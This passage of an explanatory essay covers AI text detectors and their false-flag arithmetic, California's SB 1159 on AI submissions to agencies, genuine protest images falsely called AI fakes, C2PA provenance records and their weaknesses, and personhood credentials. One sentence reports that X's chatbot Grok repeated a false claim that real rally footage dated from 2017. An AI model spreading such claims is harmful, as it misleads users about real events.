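A fairer survey would draw senders at random from both sides, try each one several times, and not count a missing reply as evidence either way. If 400 people out of 20,000 replied, and they were typical of the rest, the agency could estimate the share of comments sent without the named person's permission to within about five percentage points. It could then adjust its view of the total, but it would have no grounds for rejecting the comment of anyone it hadn't reached.

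### The arithmetic of an AI text detector

An AI text detector is software that estimates from the wording whether a machine wrote a passage. It appeals to agencies because it can check every comment at once without anyone having to phone the commenters. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, 2,000 forged by software and 18,000 written by residents. A detector that catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 1,800 forged comments and 900 genuine ones.

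| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forged | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 900 | 17,100 | 18,000 |
| Total | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

A third of the flagged comments are genuine, so an agency that deleted them all would discard comments from 900 residents. That share rises when forgery is rarer. If only 200 of the 20,000 comments were forged, the detector would flag 180 forged comments and 990 genuine ones, so 85% of the flags would be wrong.

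The detector is much better at estimating the total. An agency that knows the two error rates can work backwards from 2,700 flags to the number of forgeries, F:

$$0.9F+0.05(20{,}000-F)=2{,}700\;\Rightarrow\;F=\frac{1{,}700}{0.85}=2{,}000$$

The agency could then tell its board that about 18,000 of the comments seem genuine, without rejecting any of them. An official who instead announced 2,700 fakes would overstate the number of fakes by 35%.

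This only works if the error rates are right for the text in question, and they vary widely. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The best detectors have since improved a great deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one commercial product, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind, even on short passages, while an open-source detector did much worse. If the false-flag rate in the example fell to 0.5%, the detector would flag only 90 genuine comments alongside the 1,800 forgeries.

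But the example assumes that residents wrote their own comments. Suppose 6,000 of the 18,000 asked a chatbot for help and sent what it gave them, which is plausible because participants in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues mostly left the AI draft unchanged. Even a detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would then flag 8,000 comments, 6,000 of them from real people, so better accuracy would not fix the problem.

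### What SB 1159 will change

California law now distinguishes between a person and a machine. SB 1159, by Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who asked how he could know what matters to the public, passed the Assembly 74–0 in August 2026, and the governor approved it on 30 September as Chapter 863. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which carries the final text, explains that most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they contain an urgency clause or a date of their own. SB 1159 has neither, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

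The law amends seven acts, which cover public records, legislative records, state and local meetings, rulemaking and hearings, environmental review, and the coast. In each, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms will not include "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots". Companies and associations still count as persons.

A separate section forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely claim that a real person submitted something to a government agency. The ban covers both invented senders and stolen names. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so someone who pastes names from a stolen list into a form letter is probably not using it. Most of the fake net neutrality comments would therefore have fallen outside the ban, and the South Coast and Bay Area emails might too, since nobody has established that AI wrote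 them. Other laws may punish that conduct, but this section sets no penalty even for what it bans.

#### The allowance for ordinary use

People may use AI to help them participate, including through assistive technology for disabled people, if the "volume and frequency" are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law sets no numerical limit, but one letter through a campaign's website is clearly ordinary and a new records request every hour is clearly not.

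The cases in between are harder. A researcher might use an agent to send an identical records request to every city in California. One request per city is ordinary, but hardly anyone files hundreds in a day. The text is unclear on whether to count requests per agency or per person. It also mentions only natural persons, so a tenants' association that uses AI to draft its comment can't rely on this allowance, although the law doesn't forbid it to use AI this way.

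#### The tool that does not read text

Under SB 1159, an agency may use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present. The tool must meet criteria in the California AI Transparency Act, as amended by SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026). The Act requires AI developers to offer a free tool that checks whether "image, video, or audio content" came from their own system. The criteria don't mention text, so the tool will not help a clerk check 5,000 emails.

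The tool could help with a video call. At a hearing in March, Cabaldon described synthetic people who might appear repeatedly before a council under different names. But the tool looks for a hidden mark that the developer's system has put in the file, so an impostor whose software leaves no mark would pass. A genuine mark doesn't prove that nobody is behind the picture either, because a shy resident might speak through an avatar.

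The Comment Integrity and Management Act would have required the federal government to check at submission that electronic comments came from human beings. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed without becoming law. Under SB 1159, a California agency decides whether a person sent a comment only after receiving it.

### The case for the bill

Supporters were mostly worried about workload. In CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), the transcript of the March hearing, Cabaldon asks how a town of fewer than 10,000 people could find comments from three or four real residents among 30,000 automated ones that arrive two days before a meeting. The detector in the example above would cut the total to about 3,000, with the few real comments still among them.

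Records requests are a heavier burden because an agency normally has ten days to decide whether it must release the documents. The Senate privacy committee's analysis estimates that a well-resourced advocacy group might file hundreds of requests a year, while an AI agent could file thousands in an afternoon. Opponents replied that agencies can already ask people to narrow a burdensome request. That works well for one enormous request, but much less well against an agent that files a new one each morning.

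Others worried more about public opinion being misrepresented. Deb (2026), writing for the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, warned of machine submissions that overstate public support or opposition. Senator Christopher Cabaldon put it more bluntly in his office's *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*: "Public comment is not for sale in California."

The evidence that legislators heard was weaker than the speeches suggested. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), quotes a letter from associations of cities and counties which said that a consultant had used AI to generate 20,000 emails to the South Coast agency and that "many" of the people whom staff contacted knew nothing of them, when the actual number was three. The Senate privacy committee's analysis attributes the 2017 net neutrality comments to AI bots, though the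 campaign it describes used interchangeable phrases. Both cases involved real deception, but the accounts given to lawmakers overstated AI's role and what investigators had proved.

Cabaldon's law also does not address his earlier worry about effortless letters, which remain legal. He was emphatic about this in June, when Assembly member Carl DeMaio asked about campaign websites that write a letter for the visitor to approve. According to the CalMatters transcript, Cabaldon said the bill would not interfere if a human being acted at all, even for one second and without really thinking. DeMaio observed that officials have always valued a preprinted postcard far less than a heartfelt letter, and they will still be free to do so.

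### The objections, and what changed

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties coalition, anticipated the liar's dividend when it told the Senate privacy committee that Californians should not have to worry that the newest reply to unwelcome speech will be "you're not human, you're an AI". It also objected, more practically, that officials would decide who is human without clear criteria. To decide accurately, they would need to ask people who they are, but California's open-meeting law for local bodies lets people comment without giving a name or address, or under an alias. A town can't simply check 5,000 emails against its list of residents, because residents have no duty to sign them.

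The First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and access to government records, feared that agencies would interrogate people who ask for documents and that some requesters would give up. It also pointed out that an agency could declare a troublesome requester to be an AI and ignore the request. An official handling a records request has a stronger motive to do this than the depot's chair, because the documents may embarrass the agency.

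In June the Assembly privacy committee agreed on three amendments with Cabaldon. The first two were the allowance for people who use AI to take part and the ban on false representation. The third replaced the phrase "artificial intelligence detection tool" with "disclosure verification tool", to match SB 1000. This change is important because it ties the law to marks that developers embed rather than to software that guesses from style.

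Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the committee that the amendments had largely dealt with the group's privacy concerns. She still asked for a no vote, arguing that the bill should not cover records requests because a requester has a right to receive something, while a commenter has only a right to be heard. She added that detectors work reasonably well on pictures but not on text, citing students wrongly accused of plagiarism. The First Amendment Coalition also remained opposed.

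The amendments protect a resident who admits to using a chatbot, but they do much less when the clerk doesn't believe a resident who typed every word, because the final law still has no criteria for telling whether someone used a chatbot.

### Who has to prove it

Cabaldon told the Assembly committee that the bill covers messages that actually came from an AI system, not those that an agency thinks did, and that a city had "better be airtight sure". Some of his local government supporters wanted commenters to declare under penalty of perjury that they were human. He refused because he didn't want to make it harder for people to prove they were human.

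The statute does not state the burden of proof, however. When a statute is unclear, a judge may consider what legislators said about it but doesn't have to adopt one senator's account. A city attorney who reads only the statute will learn that the city "may" use a tool, but not how sure the city must be.

SB 1159 has no appeal procedure either. In March, Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked whether a city that wrongly excluded a person might violate the First Amendment. Cabaldon accepted the general point and asked what recourse the other 1% would have if an agency got it right 99% of the time. In a batch of 18,000 genuine comments, that would be 180 people. The final text contains no answer to his question. Residents could still go to court under older laws, and people have a well-established right to sue when an agency refuses their records request. But SB 1159 doesn't require an agency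 to tell people that it has classed them as machines, so a commenter might never learn that there was anything to challenge.

It also doesn't require an agency to test both sides. A board could check every comment opposing its plan and none supporting it, as the tax's supporters did with the sign-ins in Washington State. The Constitution limits how far officials can treat speech differently because of its viewpoint, but residents could use that protection only if they found out about the selective checking.

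A council chair who wants to ignore 5,000 genuine emails about a waste depot doesn't need SB 1159. The council can enter every email in the record, hold its hearing and approve the depot, while the chair tells the newspaper that bots wrote the emails. Formally refusing them as non-human would be riskier, because a resident who found out could sue, and the council would have to show a judge its evidence.

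## Protest footage called AI-generated, and what provenance records can settle

Residents who expect the council chair to blame bots for their emails can march to the town hall instead. A councillor who sees 600 people in the square won't doubt that they are real. But most voters will see the march only on a screen, and software can generate video of a crowd too. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false denials mostly failed against video, but the last experiment ran in November 2022, when convincing fake video was still rare.

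### Real crowds that people called fake

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for US president, spoke at an airport outside Detroit to a crowd that her campaign put at about 15,000. Four days later her opponent, Donald Trump, wrote on his social network that nobody had been at the plane and that Harris had "A.I.'d" the photograph. As evidence, he said the side of the aircraft showed no reflection of the crowd. He also said Harris should be disqualified because a fake picture would be election interference.

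A member of Harris's staff had taken the photograph, but news agencies and people in the crowd had recorded the same scene from other positions. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, tested the picture and found no evidence that AI had generated it. A large crowd produces hundreds of independent recordings, so Trump's claim was much easier to refute than a similar claim about 5,000 emails would be.

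On 18 October 2025, opponents of President Trump held "No Kings" rallies across the United States, and the news channel MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a packed Boston Common. Users of X claimed that the footage came from a 2017 demonstration, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, repeated the claim when people asked about it. Journalists confirmed that the footage was from the day of the rallies. The false claim was plausible without any mention of AI because people have passed off old protest footage as new for years.

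A government's opponents can also falsely call real images AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026, with Mahsa Alimardani) describes a case that followed American strikes on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was genuine. Although the photograph did not show a protest, the case is relevant because the Iranian state has itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. Its record of lying made the false accusation easier to believe, and bereaved families had to prove that their children were dead.

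The French case is less clear-cut. On 17 October 2026 protests over school conditions and living costs turned into riots and looting in Paris and other cities. Trump blamed Muslim migrants, without evidence. Four days later President Emmanuel Macron told reporters in Qatar that he had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France", according to *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The agency noted that Macron did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

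Some images certainly were false. Enikos' *Οι AI φωτογραφίες από τις διαδηλώσεις που έκαναν τον γύρο του κόσμου* (2026), a Greek news report, lists fake images of a protester dressed as the Pink Panther, a half-naked elderly couple, and Palestinian flags under the Eiffel Tower. Macron did not deny the riots, and he spoke of the looting as a fact. But real footage of the violence was circulating beside the fakes, and a viewer who had watched a genuine clip of people stoning police vehicles could not tell whether Macron meant that clip.

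*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests a sensible standard for officials who call footage fake. They should name the clip, describe a check that others can repeat, and correct the claim if it turns out to be wrong. Macron's remark met none of these conditions. No one has shown that he called a real recording fake, so this failure doesn't make the remark an opportunistic dismissal. But the public, like the environmental groups that Rasmussen accused without naming, has no specific claim to check.

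### Fake crowds at real protests

On 13 August 2026 thousands of Australian students walked out of class to protest against Pauline Hanson, leader of the right-wing One Nation party. Several Facebook pages then posted AI-generated pictures that made the crowds look larger than they were, Lee reported for the Australian Associated Press in *AI images flood Facebook after anti-Hanson student protests*. In one picture, the same dark-haired student in glasses appears several times. Another shows students outside Parliament House in Canberra, although the Canberra protesters gathered at a university campus. Users in Sri Lanka ran two of the pages.

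Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (November 2026) examined a video that appeared to show a huge British march with Union Jacks and St George's flags. A voice in it complains that "the mainstream media refuses to show you this", but the video was AI-generated and there was no such march to show.

Such fakes appear on both the left and the right, and they can damage the cause they seem to support. Anyone who wants to belittle the Australian walkout can now truthfully say that AI-generated pictures exaggerated its size, and let listeners conclude that the students were fake too.

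Fact-checkers identified some of the Australian fakes by the garbled writing on the banners, but this clue can also mislead. Rigot describes Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was misspelled. Both he and the blanket were real. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles and home-made placards.

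Stronger evidence came from marks that AI companies hide in the images their products generate. Google's tool detected an invisible watermark in two of the Australian pictures, and OpenAI's tool detected identifying data in a third. These marks can show that an image is AI-generated, but their absence shows very little. Someone who wants to prove that a crowd was real needs a record that starts when the camera captures the image.

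### How a provenance record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the main standard for provenance records. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the first consumer camera to use the standard was a Leica that went on sale in October 2023. Suppose a resident photographs the march against the depot with a camera that supports the standard, and the local paper prints a cropped version.

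1. **Hashing.** The camera runs the image file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. If someone alters a single pixel, the function gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
2. **Writing the manifest.** The camera writes a list of statements about the photograph, such as the device, the time, and whether AI was involved. The list includes the hash, which ties it to this file and no other. C2PA calls this package a manifest.
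3. **Signing.** The camera holds a secret key and uses it to compute a digital signature on the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Without this step, a forger could change the picture, compute a new hash and write a new manifest.
4. **Linking the key to a name.** A certificate states whose key it is, for instance a particular manufacturer's. An authority signs the certificate, a higher authority vouches for that one, and the chain ends with an authority on a list that the checking software trusts. Web browsers use the same kind of chain to check a bank's website.
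5. **Recording edits.** When the paper crops the picture, the hash changes. Its editing program therefore writes a new manifest, which states that someone cropped the image and includes the original manifest as its source. The program signs the new one with its own key.
6. **Checking.** A reader's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and follows the chain of certificates.

In symbols, let x be the file that the reader has, h the hash stored in the manifest m, and σ the signature. The record is valid if

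$$H(x)=h\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\,m,\,\sigma)=\text{true}$$

and if the certificate for the public key leads back to a trusted authority. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists three possible results for a file. It may have a manifest whose hash matches, a manifest whose hash doesn't match, or no manifest. A mismatch means that the file changed after signing, while a file without a manifest may be anything.

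### What a valid record proves

A valid provenance record shows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about the file, and that the signed part has not changed since. This is evidence about the file's history, not about whether the picture gives a true account of the march. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) complain in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that promotional material for C2PA has sometimes blurred this distinction.

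The difference matters a lot for protests, because people can belittle a crowd in so many ways:

| What a critic says about the picture | What a valid camera record adds |
| --- | --- |
| AI generated the crowd | Strong evidence against the claim |
| The footage is years old | The recorded date, if the reader can trust it |
| The caption names the wrong city | The recorded place, if the camera stored one |
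| Organisers paid people to stand there | Nothing |
| Tight framing makes 60 people look like 600 | Almost nothing |
| Some unspecified images are fake | Nothing, because there is no file to check |

A signed photograph would have directly answered Trump's claim about Detroit. It would not have stopped him from saying that Harris had bused the people in, as Kevin O'Leary said of the protesters in Utah. Answering that accusation requires evidence about the people themselves, and establishing the crowd's size requires a wide view of the whole square or an independent count.

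Cameras can also sign pictures of things that never happened. If someone photographs a screen displaying an AI-generated crowd, the record will correctly show that a camera took the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a more direct failure, in which a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one widely used checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the cancellation.

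Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses in the standard. An attacker could replace the timestamp on some files without detection, which would make a record less useful in a dispute like the one over the Boston footage. Some records also fail verification after a certificate expires. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though nobody had changed the file. A politician who disputes a photograph two years after a march could point to a failed check like this one. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone and the January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the researchers found that the April 2026 version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

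### Where records get lost, and who can't afford one

Provenance records most often fail because the file loses its manifest. Screenshots, format conversions and most uploads remove it, so footage that had a record on the photographer's phone often has none by the time a voter sees it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded files that carried standard signs of AI origin. Only 61% received a label, and the platforms commonly stripped the signs after upload. The audit used AI-generated files, but a platform that removes the manifest from a synthetic picture will probably remove it from a genuine one too.

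A watermark can help recover a lost manifest if the camera or editing program hid the watermark in the image itself and someone stored a copy of the manifest online. Checking software can then use the watermark to find that copy. *Media Integrity and Authentication* cautions that a watermark alone cannot establish with high confidence that a file is an exact copy, so the software still has to compare the hashes, which won't match if a platform has compressed the video.

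Most phones and cameras in use don't sign what they record, and their owners will keep them for years. Editing a genuine picture in a program that doesn't support the standard also leaves a gap in its history.

Provenance records can endanger some protesters. A manifest need not name the photographer, but it may include the time, place and device, which police would want to know about someone who filmed them beating a demonstrator. If a device uses the same certificate for every picture, an investigator could also link an anonymous video to holiday photographs the owner posted under their own name.

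The standard tries to reduce this risk by letting a device keep the location outside the protected part of the file, so that the owner can delete it later without breaking the signature. This makes the location weaker evidence. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location into the unprotected part of a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed it without any warning. They recommend protecting the whole file and handling deletions with extra signatures.

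A protester could also send a video privately to a newsroom, which would check it, remove anything that identifies the sender and sign the result with its own key. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes how the BBC, which helped to found C2PA, has been attaching its journalists' verification work to the images and videos it publishes. Viewers would still have to trust the newsroom, and the people most inclined to believe that a protest is fake may not trust it.

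### When a missing record becomes a reason for doubt

If signed pictures become common, people may start to treat unsigned ones as suspect. The formula for the liar's dividend in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this worry precise. The earlier example assumed that nobody signs recordings. Keep its detector and its listeners who think that one recording in five is a forgery, but let c, the share of genuine recordings with a provenance record, rise above zero. Assume also that no forgery carries a valid record. The chance that an unsigned recording is forged, once the detector has passed it, is then

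$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.76\,(1-c)}$$

| Share of genuine recordings with a record (c) | Chance that an unsigned recording is forged |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 95% | 72% |

The unsigned recording is the same in every row, but its owner loses credibility as other people adopt the technology. Those people benefit because a false denial of a signed recording is now barely plausible under these calculations. The standard therefore shifts the harm of the liar's dividend from people with provenance records to people without them.

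The table applies only if c is the rate for the kind of footage in question. Suppose that 95% of genuine news photographs carry a record, but only 10% of genuine protest videos do, because protesters use old phones, fear the police or post on platforms that strip the data. The chance that a protest video without a record is forged is then about 13%, hardly more than if no footage carried records. A viewer used to seeing records on news photographs may apply the 95% figure by mistake and put the chance at 72%. A politician can encourage this mistake just by saying, truthfully, that the video has no record.

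*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends provenance records first for official announcements, widely seen news, election information, evidence and financial transactions, and accepts that everything else will stay uncertain. That is a reasonable way to spend money, but it would help institutions before residents who film protests on their phones.

### What experiments found about labels

People already doubt genuine protest coverage. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article about the Los Angeles protests, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI version. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 42.9% of those who saw it with the photographer's name and agency. Of those who saw an unlabelled AI image, 45.8% said it was AI-generated,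 so readers could barely tell the two apart.

The question allowed only yes or no, which probably inflated the figures. People who believed the picture was synthetic, including those shown a real one, were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter. But the researchers randomised which picture people saw, not whether they believed it was synthetic, so some readers may have suspected the picture because they already disliked the outlet.

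In the largest test of provenance labels rather than plain photo credits, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). Some previews had no label, some had only a small logo, and others added details such as the date, the place and the editing history. The table gives the gains over no label, in points on a seven-point scale.

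| Label on a genuine image | Credibility of the images | Trust in the outlet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logo only | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Source, date and place | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Full details and checks | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The logo alone did not raise trust among American participants. Outlets with poor reputations gained slightly more than trusted ones. These results are encouraging, but most of the articles were about business and finance, the labels were prominent, and the researchers invented some details when the real ones weren't public. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people value a detailed record on an uncontroversial picture, but weaker evidence that they would value one on a protest picture that half the audience wants to dismiss.

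In practice, readers might not see those details. In a smaller study of 202 people, *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues found that a C2PA label did not significantly raise trust in the image, though it did raise trust in the article. Across the three labels they tested, 44% of participants thought the label rated the article's trustworthiness. Only 4% of those shown the C2PA label clicked for an explanation. If people read a label on a crowd photograph as approval of the story beside it, a valid record could make a false caption more believable.

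Incomplete provenance records can mislead people. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), 595 people in the US and UK rated posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people trusted media less when the record was incomplete, which sometimes made their judgments less accurate. A genuine photograph of a march could have an incomplete record if someone cropped it in an old program.

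Labelling some AI images can slightly increase belief in unlabelled ones. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users a mix of real and AI-generated posts, many of them about politics and protests. When some of the AI images carried a label, belief in the labelled images fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in unlabelled images rose by about 0.06. The rise was clearest for genuine images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect from two experiments with 11,044 people.

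Genuine pictures without a label became slightly more believable because the labels marked fakes, which made a missing label a good sign. This doesn't contradict the worry about unsigned footage, because provenance records mark genuine pictures, so a missing record is a bad sign. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Pennycook and others, in which adding "verified" labels to some headlines cancelled the extra belief that unlabelled ones had gained. If pictures work the same way, marking genuine footage would remove the small benefit that unmarked protest videos get from labels on fakes, and might make those videos less believable than they would be with no labels at all.

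Labels on AI images can also make people doubt true claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested this in a survey of 1,354 people, who became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. An activist who illustrates a real march with a generated picture may therefore make people more likely to doubt the march, even if the picture is honestly labelled.

None of these experiments included a politician who called a genuine picture fake. Researchers could test this by showing people real protest footage, with or without a provenance record, and then a leader's denial.

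### What the law requires, and when

California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August 2026 to match the European Union's AI Act, and added later deadlines for platforms and cameras. Those deadlines were still in place in July, when National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) listed the duties. On 30 September, SB 1000 rewrote many of the developers' duties with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The bill also removed an exemption for AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users.

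| Date | Place | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | AI providers must mark synthetic output so that machines can recognise it, and professional users must disclose deepfakes |
| 2 August 2026 | California | AI developers must put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must look for standard provenance data and show users when it is present |
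| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras and phones must offer to embed a provenance record |

The European duties began on schedule, though Popular AI reports that the European Commission allows a transition for some existing systems. The duties apply to synthetic material and don't require anyone to record the origin of genuine footage. They help a protester in Marseille only indirectly, if marks on fake riot pictures make the fakes easier to identify.

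The two later Californian duties are more relevant to genuine recordings. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, platforms must not knowingly remove provenance data that follows the accepted standards if keeping it is technically feasible. That would address the most common way records are lost. The camera rule makes recording provenance the default setting, which is convenient for users such as tourists but puts demonstrators at risk if they don't know about it.

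According to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of AB 853, the aim is to classify content on a large scale "as either authentic or artificial". Genuine footage without a signature fits neither class, and it will be common. The camera rule covers only devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 onwards, so for years after that many residents will still film marches on phones that don't sign their footage.

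## How personhood credentials work and what they can prove

Personhood credentials address a council's doubt that 5,000 different people sent 5,000 emails, which a provenance record can't do because it describes a file. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, can trace what the holder does with it or connect the holder's activity on different sites. The first requirement stops a campaign from inventing people, and the second stops the system from becoming a register of who holds which opinions. The design relies on AI being unable to pass for a person face to face or break modern cryptography, which Adler and colleagues thought was true in 2024.

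### From enrolment to signature

Suppose residents start an online petition against the waste depot and want to show that every signature comes from a different person. One of them, Maya, applies for a credential from an issuer, which might be a government office or a charity. The issuer checks that she is a real person who has not already received one. Her phone then creates two linked numbers, a secret key that never leaves the phone and a public key that she gives to the issuer. The issuer either signs the public key or adds it to a published list of valid keys.

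An issuer that checks passports can record that Maya has used her passport number without recording which key she registered. It can then refuse a second application without knowing which credential is hers. It also has to hide when each key was registered, because anyone who saw that a key was added to the list at 10:42 and that Maya had an appointment at 10:40 could link the key to her.

When Maya signs the petition, her phone must prove that it holds the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. For example, Maya could convince a colour-blind man that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Maya can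 see the answer, but someone who saw two identical balls would be right only half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man can be almost sure that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

Maya's phone does the same thing with arithmetic. It answers challenges that only someone with a listed secret key could answer reliably, and the answers don't help anyone work out her key or find her entry on the list.

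This proof alone would not stop Maya from signing twice, since each proof looks new. Her phone therefore also computes a service-specific pseudonym, a number that depends on her secret key *s* and the name of the service *d*:

$$N = H(s, d)$$

Here *H* is a hash function, like the one a camera uses in a provenance record. The same inputs always give the same number, so if Maya tries to sign "depot petition" again, the site receives a pseudonym it already has and rejects the signature. The zero-knowledge proof also covers *N*, so she can't make up a number. If she later joins a patients' forum, her phone produces an unrelated number because the name of the service is different. The forum and the petition site could pool all their records and still not find that they had a member in common.

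The issuer must never learn *s*. If it did, it could compute every holder's petition pseudonym and see who had signed. The secret must also be too long to guess. A nine-digit national ID number would not work, because a computer can quickly try all billion possibilities.

Whoever chooses the service name decides how much a person's actions reveal. If the council uses the name "town council" for every petition, it can see that the same unnamed person opposed the depot, a bypass and the chair's pay rise, and identifying that person once would expose all three. Using a separate name for each petition prevents this, but then nobody can tell how many people signed more than one. If one petition collects 3,000 signatures and another collects 2,500, the number of people who signed at least one is somewhere between 3,000 and 5,500. Porcelli (2026) makes the same point in *Clear Human Web* about websites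 that count their visitors this way. Nobody can correct the total without breaking the privacy the system promises.

The petition site can publish every pseudonym with its proof. A reporter could then check all the signatures on a laptop instead of ringing thirty residents, and Maya could recompute her own pseudonym to confirm that the site had counted her. In a footnote, Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could help consultations withstand claims that bots had influenced the result. One drawback is that if a campaign paid for signatures, Maya could use the published list to prove to it that she had signed.

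### Three ways to check that an applicant is new

Adler and colleagues do not recommend a particular issuer, and they disagree among themselves about which method is best. Each method has a different weakness.

| Method | How the issuer limits people to one credential | Main weakness | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government ID | Accepts each passport or tax number once | Excludes people without documents | EU Digital Identity Wallet, due in December 2026 |
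| Biometrics | Compares a scan of the eye, palm or finger with earlier scans | Requires sensitive data and a trustworthy scanner | World ID, about 18 million people |
| Vouching | Asks existing members to confirm a newcomer | One person can join through two separate circles of friends | Proof of Humanity, about 17,000 members in 2022 |

The European Union has the most ambitious plan based on government ID. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free wallet, an app that holds official identity data, by 24 December 2026. Using the wallet will be optional. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three countries had delivered one. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline, partly because the European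 Commission was still working on certification requirements.

Even a finished wallet would not yet be a personhood credential as Adler and colleagues define it. Porcelli says the identity data is unique to each person within a member state, and according to a Commission paper, possessing it would be enough to indicate a human being. But if two websites ask the same wallet for ordinary proof, they can tell that they are dealing with the same person. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this, and one scheme runs in less than a second on a phone, but the EU's reference app does not have them switched on.

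The wallet's pseudonyms have a more serious flaw for petitions. Wallets must be able to create a different pseudonym for each organisation, but a user can hold several for the same organisation, or delete one and get another, so Maya could sign ten times. The council could stop her by asking for her name, but it would then know who opposed it. The Commission has discussed pseudonyms limited to a fixed number per person as a defence against troll farms. These are a written requirement, but no wallet release includes them.

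An organisation must also register before it can query a wallet, which is a lot to ask of a residents' group. Porcelli proposes a single registered issuer that would check the wallet once and give its owner a supply of anonymous tokens, which any site could accept without registering. Nobody has yet deployed such a system for this purpose.

World ID is the largest biometric system. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that the person is unique (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project. *Personhood credentials* lists three corresponding authors, two of whom also worked at OpenAI, though the paper states that it does not endorse World ID or any other system. World's design comes closer to the two requirements than the EU wallet does, because it uses zero-knowledge proofs and a separate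 pseudonym for each context.

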